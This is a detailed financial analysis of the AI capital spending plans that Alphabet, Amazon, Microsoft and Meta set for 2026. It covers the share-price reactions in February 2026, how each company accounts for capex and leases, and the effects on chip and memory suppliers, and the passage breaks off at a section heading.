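The following months did not provide a clean test either. By 20 February Microsoft's shares had fallen nearly 18% since the January results, which Otto attributed both to fears for the software business and to the scale of the spending. Meta's shares had also slipped. In July, Microsoft's shares jumped after its results and led a recovery in the American market, as Choe (2026) reported in *Microsoft leads stock comeback from Wednesday carnage*. S&P Global attributed the rise to faster growth at Azure, strong profitability and greater confidence that the AI investments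 were paying off. But analysts also cut their forecasts of Microsoft's capital spending by 6.9% after the July results, so investors saw faster growth and lower expected spending at the same time.

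## Alphabet and Amazon in February 2026

Alphabet published its results on 4 February 2026, a week after Microsoft and Meta, and Amazon followed on 5 February. Both planned to spend far more than analysts expected, and both reported faster cloud growth than forecast. Alphabet's shares closed only 0.55% lower on the next trading day, while Amazon's fell 5.6%. Technology shares had been falling since late January, so the two plans explain only part of that week's losses.

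### Alphabet's plan and how the company sets it

Alphabet planned to spend $175–185 billion in 2026, about double the $91.4 billion it spent in 2025. Analysts had expected an average of about $115 billion, according to data from the financial information company LSEG in RTÉ's *Alphabet says capital spending in 2026 could double, cloud business booms* (2026), or $119.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet Plans Record Spending in Race to Win AI Customers* (2026). The midpoint of Alphabet's range was 51–56% above these averages. Meta's plan, a week earlier, had exceeded forecasts by 13%.

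In Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), chief financial officer Ashkenazi names four uses for the new computing capacity. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, needs it to develop new models. Google services such as Search and YouTube use it to improve their products and make advertising more effective. Cloud customers rent it. Some of the spending also goes to Other Bets such as Waymo.

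Ashkenazi gave no dollar amounts for the four uses, but she expected just over half of Alphabet's machine-learning computing power to go to the cloud business in 2026. Google Cloud brought in only 16% of Alphabet's revenue in the December quarter. That computing share doesn't mean half of the $180 billion is for the cloud, because capital spending also pays for offices and for computers that do other work. Microsoft disclosed less about how it divides its GPUs.

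Mark Shmulik of Bernstein asked whether Alphabet works towards a target for operating income or free cash flow when it decides how much to invest. Ashkenazi said Alphabet first looks at what its own divisions and outside customers need, and estimates what each investment could yield in the near and long term. It sets a company-wide total based on these needs and estimates, its cash flow and the strength of its balance sheet. It then uses the same estimates to divide the total among its businesses, and reviews the split during the year as conditions change. Ashkenazi named no target or minimum return, so outsiders cannot tell how far expected returns would have to fall before Alphabet spent less.

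### Why the money arrives too late for the 2026 shortage

Alphabet, like Microsoft and Meta, was short of computing capacity. When Eric Sheridan of Goldman Sachs asked how the company would close the gap, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, answered that progress in 2026 would be "a function of what we have done in the prior years". A company must secure land, power, a building and chips before a new data centre can operate, and Pichai said that some waiting times in the supply chain were getting longer.

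On this account, the capacity available in early 2026 came largely from the $52.5 billion that Alphabet spent in 2024 and the $91.4 billion it spent in 2025. Much of the 2026 spending will relieve shortages in 2027 and later. Pichai expected Alphabet to remain short of capacity throughout 2026 despite doubling its spending.

The delay should be shorter for servers, which account for about 60% of the spending, than for buildings, because a company that already has a finished building with power can fill it fairly quickly. But Ashkenazi also said that spending would rise during the year. The plan averages $45 billion a quarter, compared with $27.9 billion in the last quarter of 2025. The largest purchases would therefore come late in 2026, too late for even the servers to do much about that year's shortage.

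The delay makes the plan harder to judge, because cloud revenue in 2026 mostly reflects earlier spending and Alphabet must commit the money before it knows how strong demand will be when the capacity opens. When Shmulik asked what worried Alphabet's executives, Pichai named computing capacity, including the need to "get our investments right for the long-term". Although Alphabet cut the unit cost of running its Gemini models by 78% during 2025, it was still short of capacity at the end of the year.

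### Alphabet's results and its shares

Google Cloud's revenue rose 48% to $17.7 billion, the fastest growth in more than four years. IEEE ComSoc's *Alphabet’s 2026 capex forecast soars* reports that analysts had expected $16.2 billion, which would have been growth of about 35%. The cloud division's operating margin (operating income as a share of revenue) rose from 17.5% to 30.1% in a year. Alphabet's total revenue of $113.8 billion and earnings of $2.82 a share also beat forecasts. Earnings per share rose 31%, partly because Alphabet's stakes in private companies gained value. Alphabet's operating income, which excludes such gains, rose 16% even after a $2.1 billion charge for share-based pay at Waymo.

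Ashkenazi said Alphabet's AI investments were "already delivering results across the business". Cloud growth only partly supports this claim. She attributed the growth to AI computing and AI software, but also to ordinary cloud services such as data analytics and to higher revenue per user from Google's office software. She did not say how much each had contributed. The spending also raises Alphabet's depreciation costs, which grew 38% in 2025 and which Ashkenazi expected to grow faster in 2026.

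Most analysts approved of Alphabet's spending. Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson told Reuters that Google Cloud had grown much faster than Azure for the first time in several years, which helped to justify the spending. Ethan Feller of Zacks Investment Research said the cloud business had proved itself and was no longer a "show me" story.

Investors took longer to decide what they thought of Alphabet's plan to double its capital spending. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet plans to double capex spending to a possible $185 billion*, reported that the shares fell more than 6% in after-hours trading, rose more than 2% while the executives were speaking, and were then down 0.4%. On 5 February, the day after the announcement, the shares were down 4% at one point, according to Nazareth (2026), in *Rout deepens on Wall Street as tech, crypto slide*, but closed down 0.55%, according to CommBank's *Wall Street ends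 sharply down as AI worries weigh* (2026). Alphabet still did better than the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, which fell 1.23% that day.

### Amazon's plan, results and profit forecast

Amazon planned to spend about $200 billion in 2026, 52% more than the $131.8 billion it spent in 2025. Fortune (2026) later reported this as a 60% increase from $128 billion, a figure that deducts asset sales and incentives, but the increase from $128 billion is 56%.

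The plan was between 25% and 38% above what analysts expected, depending on the forecast. Capital Brief gave LSEG's average forecast of $144.7 billion, The Irish Times put the plan $50 billion above expectations, and CRN's *Amazon Q4 Earnings* used a forecast of $160 billion.

AWS revenue grew 24% to $35.6 billion, while analysts had expected 21% growth. This was its fastest growth in 13 quarters, up from 20% in the previous quarter. Amazon's total revenue of $213.4 billion also beat forecasts.

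Amazon earned $1.95 a share in the quarter. GeekWire (2026) reported that this just missed expectations, while Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%* said that it met them. Any shortfall had little to do with AI. Amazon took $2.4 billion of special charges, or about 22 cents a share before tax, for an Italian tax dispute, a lawsuit, severance pay, and assets that had lost value, mainly at its physical stores.

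Amazon's forecast for the first quarter of 2026 was a clearer disappointment. The company expected operating income of $16.5–21.5 billion, and even the top of that range was below the analysts' average of $22.04 billion given in a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail (2026). The midpoint, $19 billion, was 14% below the average and only 3% above operating income a year earlier.

Amazon attributed part of the weakness to businesses other than the cloud. Its satellite internet service, Leo, would cost about $1 billion more than a year earlier, and it was also investing in very fast deliveries and cutting prices in its stores abroad. If analysts had not already allowed for the satellite costs, these explain about a third of the gap between the midpoint of Amazon's forecast and the analysts' average. Amazon did not mention depreciation in its explanation, but its depreciation and amortisation charge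 rose 25% from a year earlier in the December quarter, to $19.5 billion.

### Jassy's case for $200 billion

On the results call, Jassy, the chief executive, said the spending would be mostly in AWS and mostly for AI. Some would be for ordinary cloud computing, which was also growing faster than Amazon had expected.

Jassy mainly argued that customers wanted more than AWS could supply. Amazon had added 3.99 gigawatts of power capacity in twelve months, according to MarketBeat, and Jassy said that AWS could have grown faster with more power. Amazon was selling its new AI capacity as fast as it could install it. Jassy also said that AWS had years of experience in forecasting demand without leaving much capacity idle, and that it had already earned good returns on its ordinary cloud business. "This isn't some sort of quixotic top-line grab," he told analysts, meaning that Amazon was not chasing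 revenue without regard to profit.

Jassy described demand for AI as a barbell. At one end, AI laboratories and a few very popular applications buy huge amounts of computing power. At the other, companies use AI to save money on tasks such as customer service and fraud detection. The middle consists of companies' main business systems, most of which have not yet moved to AI, and new businesses that run on AI from the start. Jassy thought the middle might become the largest and most durable part, and that Amazon's own chips would help create that demand by making AI cheaper to run.

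The claim that demand exceeds supply is as hard to check as Microsoft's, but AWS's faster growth and its large backlog both support it.

Selling capacity quickly does not guarantee a good return on it. AWS's operating income rose 18%, less than its revenue, so its operating margin fell from about 37% to 35% in a year. (CRN reported that the margin rose 0.4 points over the year, which does not fit Amazon's own figures and may be a comparison with the previous quarter.) A large part of Amazon's plan also depends on a forecast that demand in the middle of the barbell will grow. If that demand is slow to develop, Amazon will rely more heavily on the AI laboratories, including OpenAI, which had recently signed an agreement with AWS and whose finances investors were starting to question.

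Jassy argued that AWS's 24% growth on annual revenue of $142 billion is very different from smaller rivals' higher percentage growth on a much smaller base. AWS did add more in dollars, with quarterly revenue up nearly $7 billion from a year earlier, compared with about $5.7 billion at Google Cloud. But Google Cloud grew from a base less than half the size, and its margin was rising while AWS's was falling.

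Investment analysts gave Reuters several reasons for doubt. Dave Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, said the market disliked so much capital spending "for these growth rates". Asit Sharma of The Motley Fool noted that the plan would exceed Amazon's operating cash flow. Luria, who had praised Alphabet's results, said Amazon had to invest this much "just to stay in the race". That is a reason to spend, but it doesn't support Jassy's promise of strong returns, because a company can be right to defend its position and still earn less than before.

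### Why Amazon's shares fell further than Alphabet's

Amazon's shares fell 10–11.5% in after-hours trading, depending on when reporters checked. They recovered about half of that loss and closed down 5.6% on 6 February, according to *Dow soars by 1,200 points to top 50,000 for the first time* (Choe, 2026). Amazon was worth about $2.4 trillion, so the fall at the close reduced its value by roughly $134 billion.

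| | Alphabet | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for 2026 | $180 billion (midpoint) | about $200 billion |
| Amount above analysts' forecasts | 51–56% | 25–38% |
| Cloud growth, result and forecast | 48%, about 35% | 24%, 21% |
| Cloud operating margin, a year earlier and latest | 17.5%, 30.1% | about 37%, 35% |
| Lowest reported after-hours move | down more than 6% | down 11.5% |
| Close on the next trading day | down 0.55% | down 5.6% |
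| S&P 500 on the same day | down 1.23% | up 2% |

The size of the spending surprise cannot explain the difference, because Alphabet's was larger in dollars and as a percentage. Reuters concluded, much as it had after Microsoft's and Meta's reports, that investors would accept soaring AI spending only from companies with results strong enough to justify it. The cloud figures fit that conclusion, since Google Cloud beat its growth forecast by about 13 percentage points and AWS by three.

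Amazon released a weak profit forecast along with its spending plan, so the share price does not show how much damage each did. The two stocks also had different starting points, with Alphabet's up 76% since the beginning of 2025 and Amazon's slightly lower than a year earlier. Investors may also have partly reacted to Amazon's plan before it was announced. Its shares fell 4.4% during normal trading on 5 February, before it reported but after Alphabet's plan had given investors reason to expect a large figure from Amazon too.

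### The fall in technology shares

Software shares started falling well before Alphabet and Amazon announced their plans. A fund that tracks the software sector lost 15% in January, its worst month since 2008, according to Axios' *The AI disruption in software is here* (2026). On 28 January Microsoft and two other large software companies, SAP and ServiceNow, published results that disappointed investors.

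At the end of January, the AI company Anthropic released tools that automate office work, including legal tasks such as reviewing contracts. Shares in legal software and data companies fell first, on 3 February. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research, lost 20% that week, its steepest weekly fall on record (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). The selling then spread across the software industry. In *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI’s path*, Ford and Reinicke (2026) attributed it to fear that AI would replace other companies' products, rather than the fear of an AI bubble behind many earlier falls. They called the threat largely hypothetical so far, since companies such as ServiceNow and Salesforce had not reported losing customers to AI.

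Chip stocks also fell. On 4 February, shortly before Alphabet reported, AMD closed down 17.3% after its own results, and the S&P 500 had its fifth loss in six days (Choe and Lichtenberg, 2026, *S&P rings up 5th loss in 6 days*).

The fall was broadest on 5 February. The S&P 500's software and services index lost 4.6%, its seventh daily fall in a row, and ten of the S&P 500's eleven sectors were down during the day. Alphabet's plan was one of several causes. Figures on job openings and unemployment claims were worse than expected, silver fell by as much as 18%, and Bitcoin dropped below $70,000.

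Most of the market recovered the next day, but Amazon did not. The S&P 500 rose 2% in its best day since May 2025, and software shares gained about 2%, according to BNN Bloomberg (2026).

### The $900 billion loss

The $900 billion figure comes from a Financial Times report of 6 February, which The Irish Times reprinted. It covers Amazon, Google (Alphabet) and Microsoft, but not Meta, and runs from the date each company published its results. The Financial Times wrote that the three were "set to lose" this amount because Amazon's shares had so far fallen only in after-hours trading.

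The report did not give each company's loss in market value, but the percentage falls and the companies' approximate values are enough to estimate it. Microsoft was worth about $3.6 trillion before its results, Alphabet about $4 trillion and Amazon about $2.4 trillion.

| Part of the loss | Fall | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft on 29 January | 10% | $357 billion |
| Microsoft from 30 January to 5 February | the rest of an 18% fall | $285 billion |
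| Alphabet on 5 February | 0.55% | $20 billion |
| Amazon after hours on 5 February | 11% | $265 billion |
| Total | | about $930 billion |

The sum is close enough to $900 billion to confirm that the figure was roughly right at the time, but it was out of date by the end of the next day. Amazon's loss at the close was about $130 billion smaller than its after-hours loss, which would reduce the estimated total to about $800 billion if the other two companies' shares had not moved.

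Microsoft accounted for about 70% of the loss. Alphabet and Amazon together lost about $285 billion at Amazon's after-hours price, or $155 billion at its closing price. The headline figure therefore greatly overstates the market's response to the two February plans.

Other reports gave similar totals for different groups of companies. According to Singh and Ahmed, the S&P 500's software and services index lost about $1 trillion between 28 January and 5 February. That index includes Microsoft, so roughly $640 billion of its loss is also in the Financial Times' figure. The Nasdaq 100, which includes all four hyperscalers and many software companies, also lost more than $1 trillion over about the same period. Adding any of these totals together would count Microsoft at least twice.

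### Spending plans and fears about software

Six of the software index's seven daily falls came before Alphabet announced its plan, so neither Alphabet's plan nor Amazon's could have caused those six. Microsoft's results, which included record capital spending, were a partial cause. But the fall on 3 February followed Anthropic's release and began with legal and data companies, which are not part of the hyperscalers' building programme.

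Amazon's fall on 6 February is better evidence that spending mattered. Software shares, chip shares and the wider market rose that day, so a general fear of AI cannot explain the fall. Amazon underperformed the S&P 500 by 7.6 percentage points, or about $180 billion in market value. That is a rough upper limit for the spending plan's effect that day, because it also includes the effect of the profit forecast.

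Some of the value that Amazon's shareholders lost may have gone to its suppliers' shareholders. Nvidia rose 7.8% and Broadcom, which also makes AI chips, rose 7.1%. Choe attributed both gains to hopes that customers would keep spending. Nvidia, the world's most valuable listed company, gained roughly $300 billion in market value, more than twice Amazon's loss. But it had fallen by about 10% earlier in the week, and part of the gain was a recovery along with the rest of the market.

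Microsoft's losses are the hardest to explain because it is both a hyperscaler and a software company. Its shares fell another 5% on 5 February, a week after its results, as other software shares also fell sharply. Fears about software are a more plausible explanation for that drop than Microsoft's capital spending, which investors already knew about. Meta, which had also published nothing new, gave up the 10% it had gained after its results.

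Apple's shares rose 7.5% after it reported record sales, led by the iPhone 17, in late January. Those sales could have lifted the shares by themselves, so the rise does not establish that investors were rewarding Apple's low capital expenditure, which was only about $12 billion in 2025.

Investors worried both that AI would destroy other companies' businesses and that it would not earn enough to repay the hyperscalers. Both fears could come true, although Julia Wang of Nomura told Bloomberg Television that "those two things can't be true at the same time" (Wittenstein and Vlastelica, 2026, *A stock market doom loop is hitting everything that touches AI*). AI could take customers from software companies while competition kept down the price of computing power. Most of the gain would then go to AI developers and their users instead of the companies that own the data centres.

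The fears can reinforce each other, because software companies are important cloud customers. On Alphabet's call, Mark Mahaney of Evercore asked whether AI would undermine software companies that buy Google's services. Pichai replied that AI was "an enabling tool", that the successful companies were building Gemini into their products, and that their use of it had grown strongly in the fourth quarter. Growing use shows that these companies were adopting AI, but not that they could maintain their prices or keep their customers.

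The losses continued after that week. By 13 February Amazon had lost about $343 billion of its value since the start of the year and Microsoft about $613 billion, according to RTÉ. Amazon's shares were on their longest losing streak in about 20 years. Wittenstein and Vlastelica put the four hyperscalers' combined loss at nearly $1.5 trillion, but they measured Alphabet's fall from a recent peak and Meta's from its high after its results, so their total is not directly comparable with the $900 billion. On 10 February the bank UBS lowered its recommendation on technology shares to neutral, partly because it thought the pace of capital spending was unsustainable. At the end of October, Fortune (2026) reported that similar fears had helped to erase another $1 trillion.

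## What counts as capital spending, and why the 2026 total rose

The four companies' combined capital spending plans for 2026 rose from about $650 billion in February to $720–740 billion in October because of higher component prices and extra capacity. An accounting change at Microsoft lowered the total by about $15 billion without changing what the company planned to build, so the October total understates the rise.

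### What each company counts

Alphabet's capital expenditure is the cash it pays for property and equipment. Amazon also forecasts cash spending, but its annual report gives a second figure for 2025, $128.3 billion, which deducts asset sales and incentives. Meta adds the principal it repays on finance leases. Microsoft counts equipment when it arrives, even if the bill comes later, and adds the full value of a finance lease in the quarter it begins.

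The same lease can produce very different capital expenditure figures under these rules. If each company took on a 15-year finance lease worth $1.5 billion, Microsoft would report $1.5 billion of capital expenditure at once. Meta would report an average of $100 million a year as it repaid the principal. Alphabet's capital expenditure and Amazon's forecast would not include the lease.

Microsoft reported $37.5 billion of capital expenditure for the last quarter of 2025. Its cash payments for property and equipment ($29.9 billion) and its finance leases ($6.7 billion) add up to $36.6 billion. The other $0.9 billion is probably equipment that Microsoft had received but not yet paid for, because Microsoft (2026) cited that kind of timing difference in explaining the next quarter's figures.

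| Microsoft ($ billion) | Capital expenditure | Cash paid | New finance leases | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 37.5 | 29.9 | 6.7 | +0.9 |
| January–March 2026 | 31.9 | 30.9 | 4.7 | −3.7 |
| April–June 2026 | 41.0 | 35.8 | 5.6 | −0.4 |

A negative remainder means that Microsoft paid for more equipment than it received. In the March quarter, its capital expenditure fell by $5.6 billion from the previous quarter, but its cash payments rose by $1 billion because it was paying for earlier deliveries. Large leases also make the quarterly figure vary, as Hood warned in April, because Microsoft counts the full value of a lease in one quarter.

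### What the figures leave out

None of the four companies counts operating leases as capital spending, since accountants treat them as rent. When a company leases a new data centre this way, only the servers it buys for the building count as capital spending. The rent reduces operating cash flow each year.

Capital spending also excludes purchase commitments until the goods arrive or the company pays for them. These commitments can be larger than the spending. According to Fitzgerald, Alphabet alone had $924 billion of them at the end of September, though some are for energy and for goods it will resell. A company's capital spending also excludes its partners' shares of joint projects, such as the data centres in Louisiana and Texas that Meta part-owns.

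### The forecasts and the spending so far

Fitzgerald's table of forecasts has no April column, so the April figures below come from Microsoft and from CFO Dive, which gives Alphabet's forecast before its July increase. Neither source gives an April forecast for Amazon or Meta.

| Plan for 2026 ($ billion) | January–February | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about 200 | – | about 220 | about 220 |
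| Alphabet | 175–185 | 180–190 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | – | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | above 140 (analysts' estimates) | about 190 | about 175 | about 170 |
| Total | about 630–660 | – | 720–745 | 720–740 |

In October, Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion and Microsoft cut its forecast by the same amount. These changes left the bottom of the combined range unchanged and lowered the top by $5 billion.

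The four companies spent just over $210 billion in the third quarter, 22% more than in the second, and more than $515 billion in the first nine months. Fitzgerald's growth rates and running totals are enough to calculate spending in most of the earlier quarters. Subtracting the nine-month spending from the October forecasts gives the amount left for the fourth quarter.

| Spending in 2026 ($ billion) | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Left for the fourth |
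|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about 46 | about 55 | 78.7 | about 41 |
| Alphabet | about 36 | about 45 | 51.4 | 63–73 |
| Meta | about 20 | about 31 | 34.9 | 49–59 |
| Microsoft | 31.9 | 41.0 | 45.2 | about 52 |
| Total | about 133 | about 172 | 210 | 205–225 |

The result for Amazon looks wrong, because a company that promises higher spending in 2027 is unlikely to cut it almost in half in the last quarter of 2026. Part of the explanation is that Fitzgerald's figures for Amazon include finance leases, while the $220 billion forecast covers only cash. Fitzgerald's text gives the cloud division's share of Amazon's third-quarter spending as over 73%, which would fit a total of about $70 billion better than $78.7 billion, and large leases could account for the difference. Even then, Amazon would have to spend much less in the fourth quarter than in the third to stay at $220 billion. If it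 matched its third-quarter figure, the four companies would spend $243–263 billion in the fourth quarter and $758–778 billion in the year.

Alphabet and Meta have the opposite problem. To reach even the bottom of their spending ranges, Alphabet must spend 23% more in the fourth quarter than in the third, and Meta must spend 41% more. Meta managed a bigger percentage rise in the spring, but from a much lower base. Late deliveries at either company would push some of its spending into 2027.

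### Higher prices

In January, Hood warned that rising memory prices would affect Microsoft's capital expenditure. In April, she attributed about $25 billion of the $190 billion that Microsoft expected to spend in calendar 2026 to higher component prices. Memory had become scarce and expensive as AI companies competed for it.

The forecast was $72 billion, or 61%, above 2025 spending. Higher prices accounted for $25 billion, which was 13% of the forecast but roughly a third of the planned increase, and would buy no additional equipment. Without that $25 billion, the increase would have been $47 billion, or 40%.

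Components are only part of the total, so their prices must have risen by more than 13%. About two thirds of Microsoft's spending in the March quarter went to short-lived assets, mainly processors. If that share held for the year and the whole price effect fell on those assets, Microsoft would pay about $127 billion for equipment that would otherwise have cost $102 billion, an average price increase of about 25%.

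The effect on profit comes later, because Microsoft spreads the cost of servers over their six-year life. An extra $25 billion adds a little over $4 billion a year to its costs once all the servers are in use.

It is harder to tell how much prices raised the other three plans. In July, Hood said that higher component prices were affecting the whole industry similarly. If price increases made up 13% of spending at all four companies, they would account for nearly $100 billion of the total, about as much as the plans have grown since February. But this doesn't show that prices explain all of that growth. Some of the price increase was already included in the first plans, and Amazon's warehouses contain far less memory than its data centres. The companies also buy different chips and agreed on prices at different times.

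### More capacity

Microsoft's April forecast was $35–38 billion above what analysts had expected just before it. Even if the analysts had allowed nothing for higher prices, at least $10 billion of that gap was for additional equipment. On the April call, Karl Keirstead of UBS noted that the forecast implied spending of about $120 billion in the second half of the year, and asked whether Microsoft could get enough components. Hood was confident it could, because much of the increase was for processors and storage, which the company can install faster than it can build a data centre.

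Microsoft added about a gigawatt of power capacity in each of the first two quarters of 2026 and expected to double its total in two years. Microsoft (2026) counted 31 new data centres in the June quarter, and the journalist 陆 (2026) reported that it opened another 24 in the September quarter. Hood said in both April and July that customers still wanted more than Microsoft could supply.

CFO Dive attributed Alphabet's $15 billion increase in July to faster investment in AI infrastructure, but did not separate higher prices from larger purchases. Google Cloud's revenue had grown 82% in a year, so a real increase in capacity is plausible. Amazon raised its plan by $20 billion between February and July, to $220 billion, and said that most of the total was for AWS.

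### Microsoft's longer building life

On 1 July 2026, Microsoft began depreciating its data centres and offices over 25 years instead of 15, a change it said reflected its experience with the buildings. This lowers yearly depreciation on a $3 billion building from $200 million to $120 million, but Hood expected it to add very little to operating income in fiscal 2027. Servers account for far more of Microsoft's depreciation than buildings do.

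The effect on capital expenditure was greater because a building's useful life helps determine how accountants classify its lease. Under American accounting rules, a lease is normally a finance lease if it covers most of the asset's remaining life, which companies often take to mean at least 75%. A 15-year lease covers all of a building's life if that life is 15 years, but only 60% if it is 25. The same contract can therefore change from a finance lease, which Microsoft counts as capital expenditure, to an operating lease, which it does not. Other tests can still make it a finance lease, for example if the payments add up to nearly the building's full value.

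Microsoft lowered its forecast for 2026 from $190 billion to about $175 billion for this reason alone. Hood said the company's investment expectations were otherwise unchanged. Dan Romanoff, an analyst at Morningstar, accepted the explanation and told clients, "We do not view this as controversial." The new period is closer to the one Alphabet uses for its longest-lived buildings.

The $15 billion reduction covers only two quarters, but it is nearly as large as Microsoft's new finance leases over the three quarters before the change, which totaled $17 billion. Microsoft must have expected bigger leases to begin in the second half of the year.

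The change in lease treatment complicates comparisons between forecasts. Analysts cut their forecasts of Microsoft's capital spending by 6.9% after the July results, when its shares rose 15.5% in a day. Microsoft had already lowered its own forecast by 7.9% because of the lease change, so the analysts may have expected no real reduction in what it would build. The October figure of $170 billion is 10–12% above analysts' estimates from before April, but under the old lease treatment it would be $185 billion, 20–22% above them.

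Microsoft's mix of spending also looks different. In the September quarter, about three quarters of its capital expenditure went to short-lived assets, up from two thirds in the June quarter. Building leases count as long-lived assets, so removing them raises the short-lived share even if Microsoft buys no more processors. If half of the $15 billion would have fallen in the September quarter, the short-lived share under the old method would have been about 64%, slightly lower than in the June quarter.

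Microsoft does not subtract the principal it repays on finance leases when it calculates free cash flow, but rent on operating leases reduces the operating cash flow it starts from. Using an operating lease for a building rather than a finance lease therefore makes capital expenditure look smaller, and may also reduce free cash flow over the life of the lease.

Adding the $15 billion back to October's $720–740 billion gives $735–755 billion on the earlier lease treatment. That is 78–83% more than the four companies spent in 2025, compared with 74–79% for the published forecasts. The changes since February, measured from the middle of each range, are as follows:

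| Company | First plan ($ billion) | October plan, old lease treatment ($ billion) | Rise ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 20 |
| Alphabet | 180 | 200 | 20 |
| Meta | 125 | 140 | 15 |
| Microsoft | 140 (estimate) | 185 | 45 |
| Total | 645 | 745 | 100 |

Without the adjustment, the total would have risen by $85 billion. Microsoft's share of the increase is exaggerated because its starting figure of $140 billion was a cautious outside estimate. Using analysts' average April forecasts of $152–155 billion instead would reduce Microsoft's rise to $30–33 billion and the total rise to $85–88 billion.

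### The last $5 billion cut

Microsoft's October reduction, from $175 billion to $170 billion, came after a spending shortfall and had nothing to do with lease accounting. The company had forecast more than $50 billion of capital expenditure for the September quarter, according to Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*, but the total was $45.2 billion. Hood said this was partly because other companies delivered capacity late, according to Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*. The shortfall was about the same size as the cut for the year, so Microsoft evidently did not expect to catch up by December.

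The delayed capacity includes contracts to use GPUs that will now begin in the first half of 2027, according to 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider article. The suppliers are probably specialist cloud companies that rent out Nvidia chips. Rented chips can count as capital expenditure if the contract is a finance lease, which would explain why a supplier's delay lowered Microsoft's figure.

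Microsoft may have caused some of the delay itself. One of its suppliers, IREN, postponed a revenue target from the end of 2026 to January or February 2027 and blamed both a customer's design change and its own suppliers' schedules. IREN did not name the customer, but EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) cites a CNBC report that Microsoft had asked for better networking equipment at IREN's sites. It also cites Bloomberg and CNBC reports, based on unnamed sources, that Microsoft was considering dropping some of these suppliers. Microsoft did not confirm this. Unless it cancels the contracts, the $5 billion in spending is postponed to 2027 rather than saved.

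### What the companies have said about 2027

Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 than in 2026, and Alphabet expects its capital spending to "increase significantly", but neither has given a figure. Fitzgerald quotes no comparable statement from Meta.

Microsoft has given guidance only for its fiscal 2027, which ends in June. In July it said that capital expenditure would grow during the year. In October, its CFO, Hood, added that growth would accelerate in the second half, from January to June 2027, according to 钛媒体's *微软CFO：预计2027财年下半年资本支出将加速增长，全年资本支出约为1700亿美元*. Hood attributed this to processor purchases, higher memory and storage costs, and third-party capacity whose delivery had been delayed until those months.

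That statement implies a rough minimum for fiscal 2027 spending. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the September quarter and has about $52 billion left for the December quarter, a total 34% higher than in the same half of the previous fiscal year. If Hood meant growth from a year earlier, spending from January to June 2027 must rise by more than 34% from $72.9 billion, to at least $98 billion. Fiscal 2027 spending would then be at least about $195 billion, compared with $145.3 billion in fiscal 2026, even though the new figure leaves out leases that the old one included.

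Fitzgerald thinks the four companies are likely to spend $1 trillion in 2027, about 37% more than the midpoint of their October plans for 2026. That would be a much slower rise than in 2026. Spending has grown so much during 2026 that four quarters at the third-quarter level would total $840 billion. To reach $1 trillion, the companies would have to average $250 billion a quarter, 19% more than they spent from July to September.

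## Chip and memory suppliers

Much of what the four companies spend on servers goes to chip and memory makers, and in 2026 the memory makers' sales grew much faster than Nvidia's. Worldwide revenue from DRAM, the working memory in servers, PCs and phones, reached $192.6 billion in the third quarter, according to the research firm TrendForce's figures in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). It had been about $54 billion in the last quarter of 2025, and most of the increase came from higher prices.

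### Where the money for a server goes

Hyperscalers usually buy finished servers from assemblers such as Foxconn and Quanta. The accelerator is usually the most expensive part. Nvidia and AMD design their own accelerators, and Broadcom helps Google turn its TPU designs into working chips. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures nearly all the leading accelerators. It also joins many of them to their memory, a step called advanced packaging. The memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC and the memory makers buy equipment from companies such as ASML of the Netherlands, the only supplier of the machines that print the finest chip patterns.

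Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. It spent about 25% of that revenue on making its products and 8% on research and other running costs, and kept 67% as operating income. TSMC, the memory makers and other suppliers therefore share about a quarter of what customers pay Nvidia. TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 62% in the last quarter of 2025, on revenue of $33.7 billion.

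A hyperscaler that designs its own accelerator avoids most of Nvidia's margin, but it must pay for the design work and still needs TSMC's factories and the same memory as Nvidia. AMD is an alternative to Nvidia but is much smaller, with revenue of $10.3 billion in the last quarter of 2025, compared with Nvidia's $57.0 billion in the three months to October 2025.

Nvidia's data centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the latest quarter. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's regulatory filing, $60.1 billion came from hyperscale customers and $47.5 billion from smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses. Sales to hyperscale customers rose about 71% in a year, and sales to the second group nearly tripled. The two categories overlap in practice because some smaller clouds rent their Nvidia chips to Microsoft.

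Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the following quarter, 12% more than in the latest one. But that quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13, so revenue per week would grow by only 4%. Nvidia also expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to fall from about 75% to 71–72%. Higher memory prices and the launch of its newest system, Vera Rubin, may both have contributed to the expected fall.

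### The suppliers' plans in February 2026

AMD's shares fell sharply in the week Alphabet and Amazon announced their plans, while Nvidia's and Broadcom's rose on 6 February. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told CNBC that day that the spending was sustainable, though his company profits from it.

The suppliers planned smaller percentage increases in their own investment than their customers did. In January TSMC said it would spend $52–56 billion in 2026, up from $40.9 billion in 2025. The midpoint was 32% higher than in 2025, compared with a 56% rise in the four hyperscalers' early plans. Micron planned to spend about $20 billion in its fiscal year to August 2026, a rise of about 45%. ASML, which depends on orders from chip factories, forecast sales of €34–39 billion, 4–19% more than in 2025.

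By October, Samsung and SK Hynix were also investing more in factories. Wang (2026) reported in *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years* that both companies still expected memory to remain scarce for years.

### Why memory ran short

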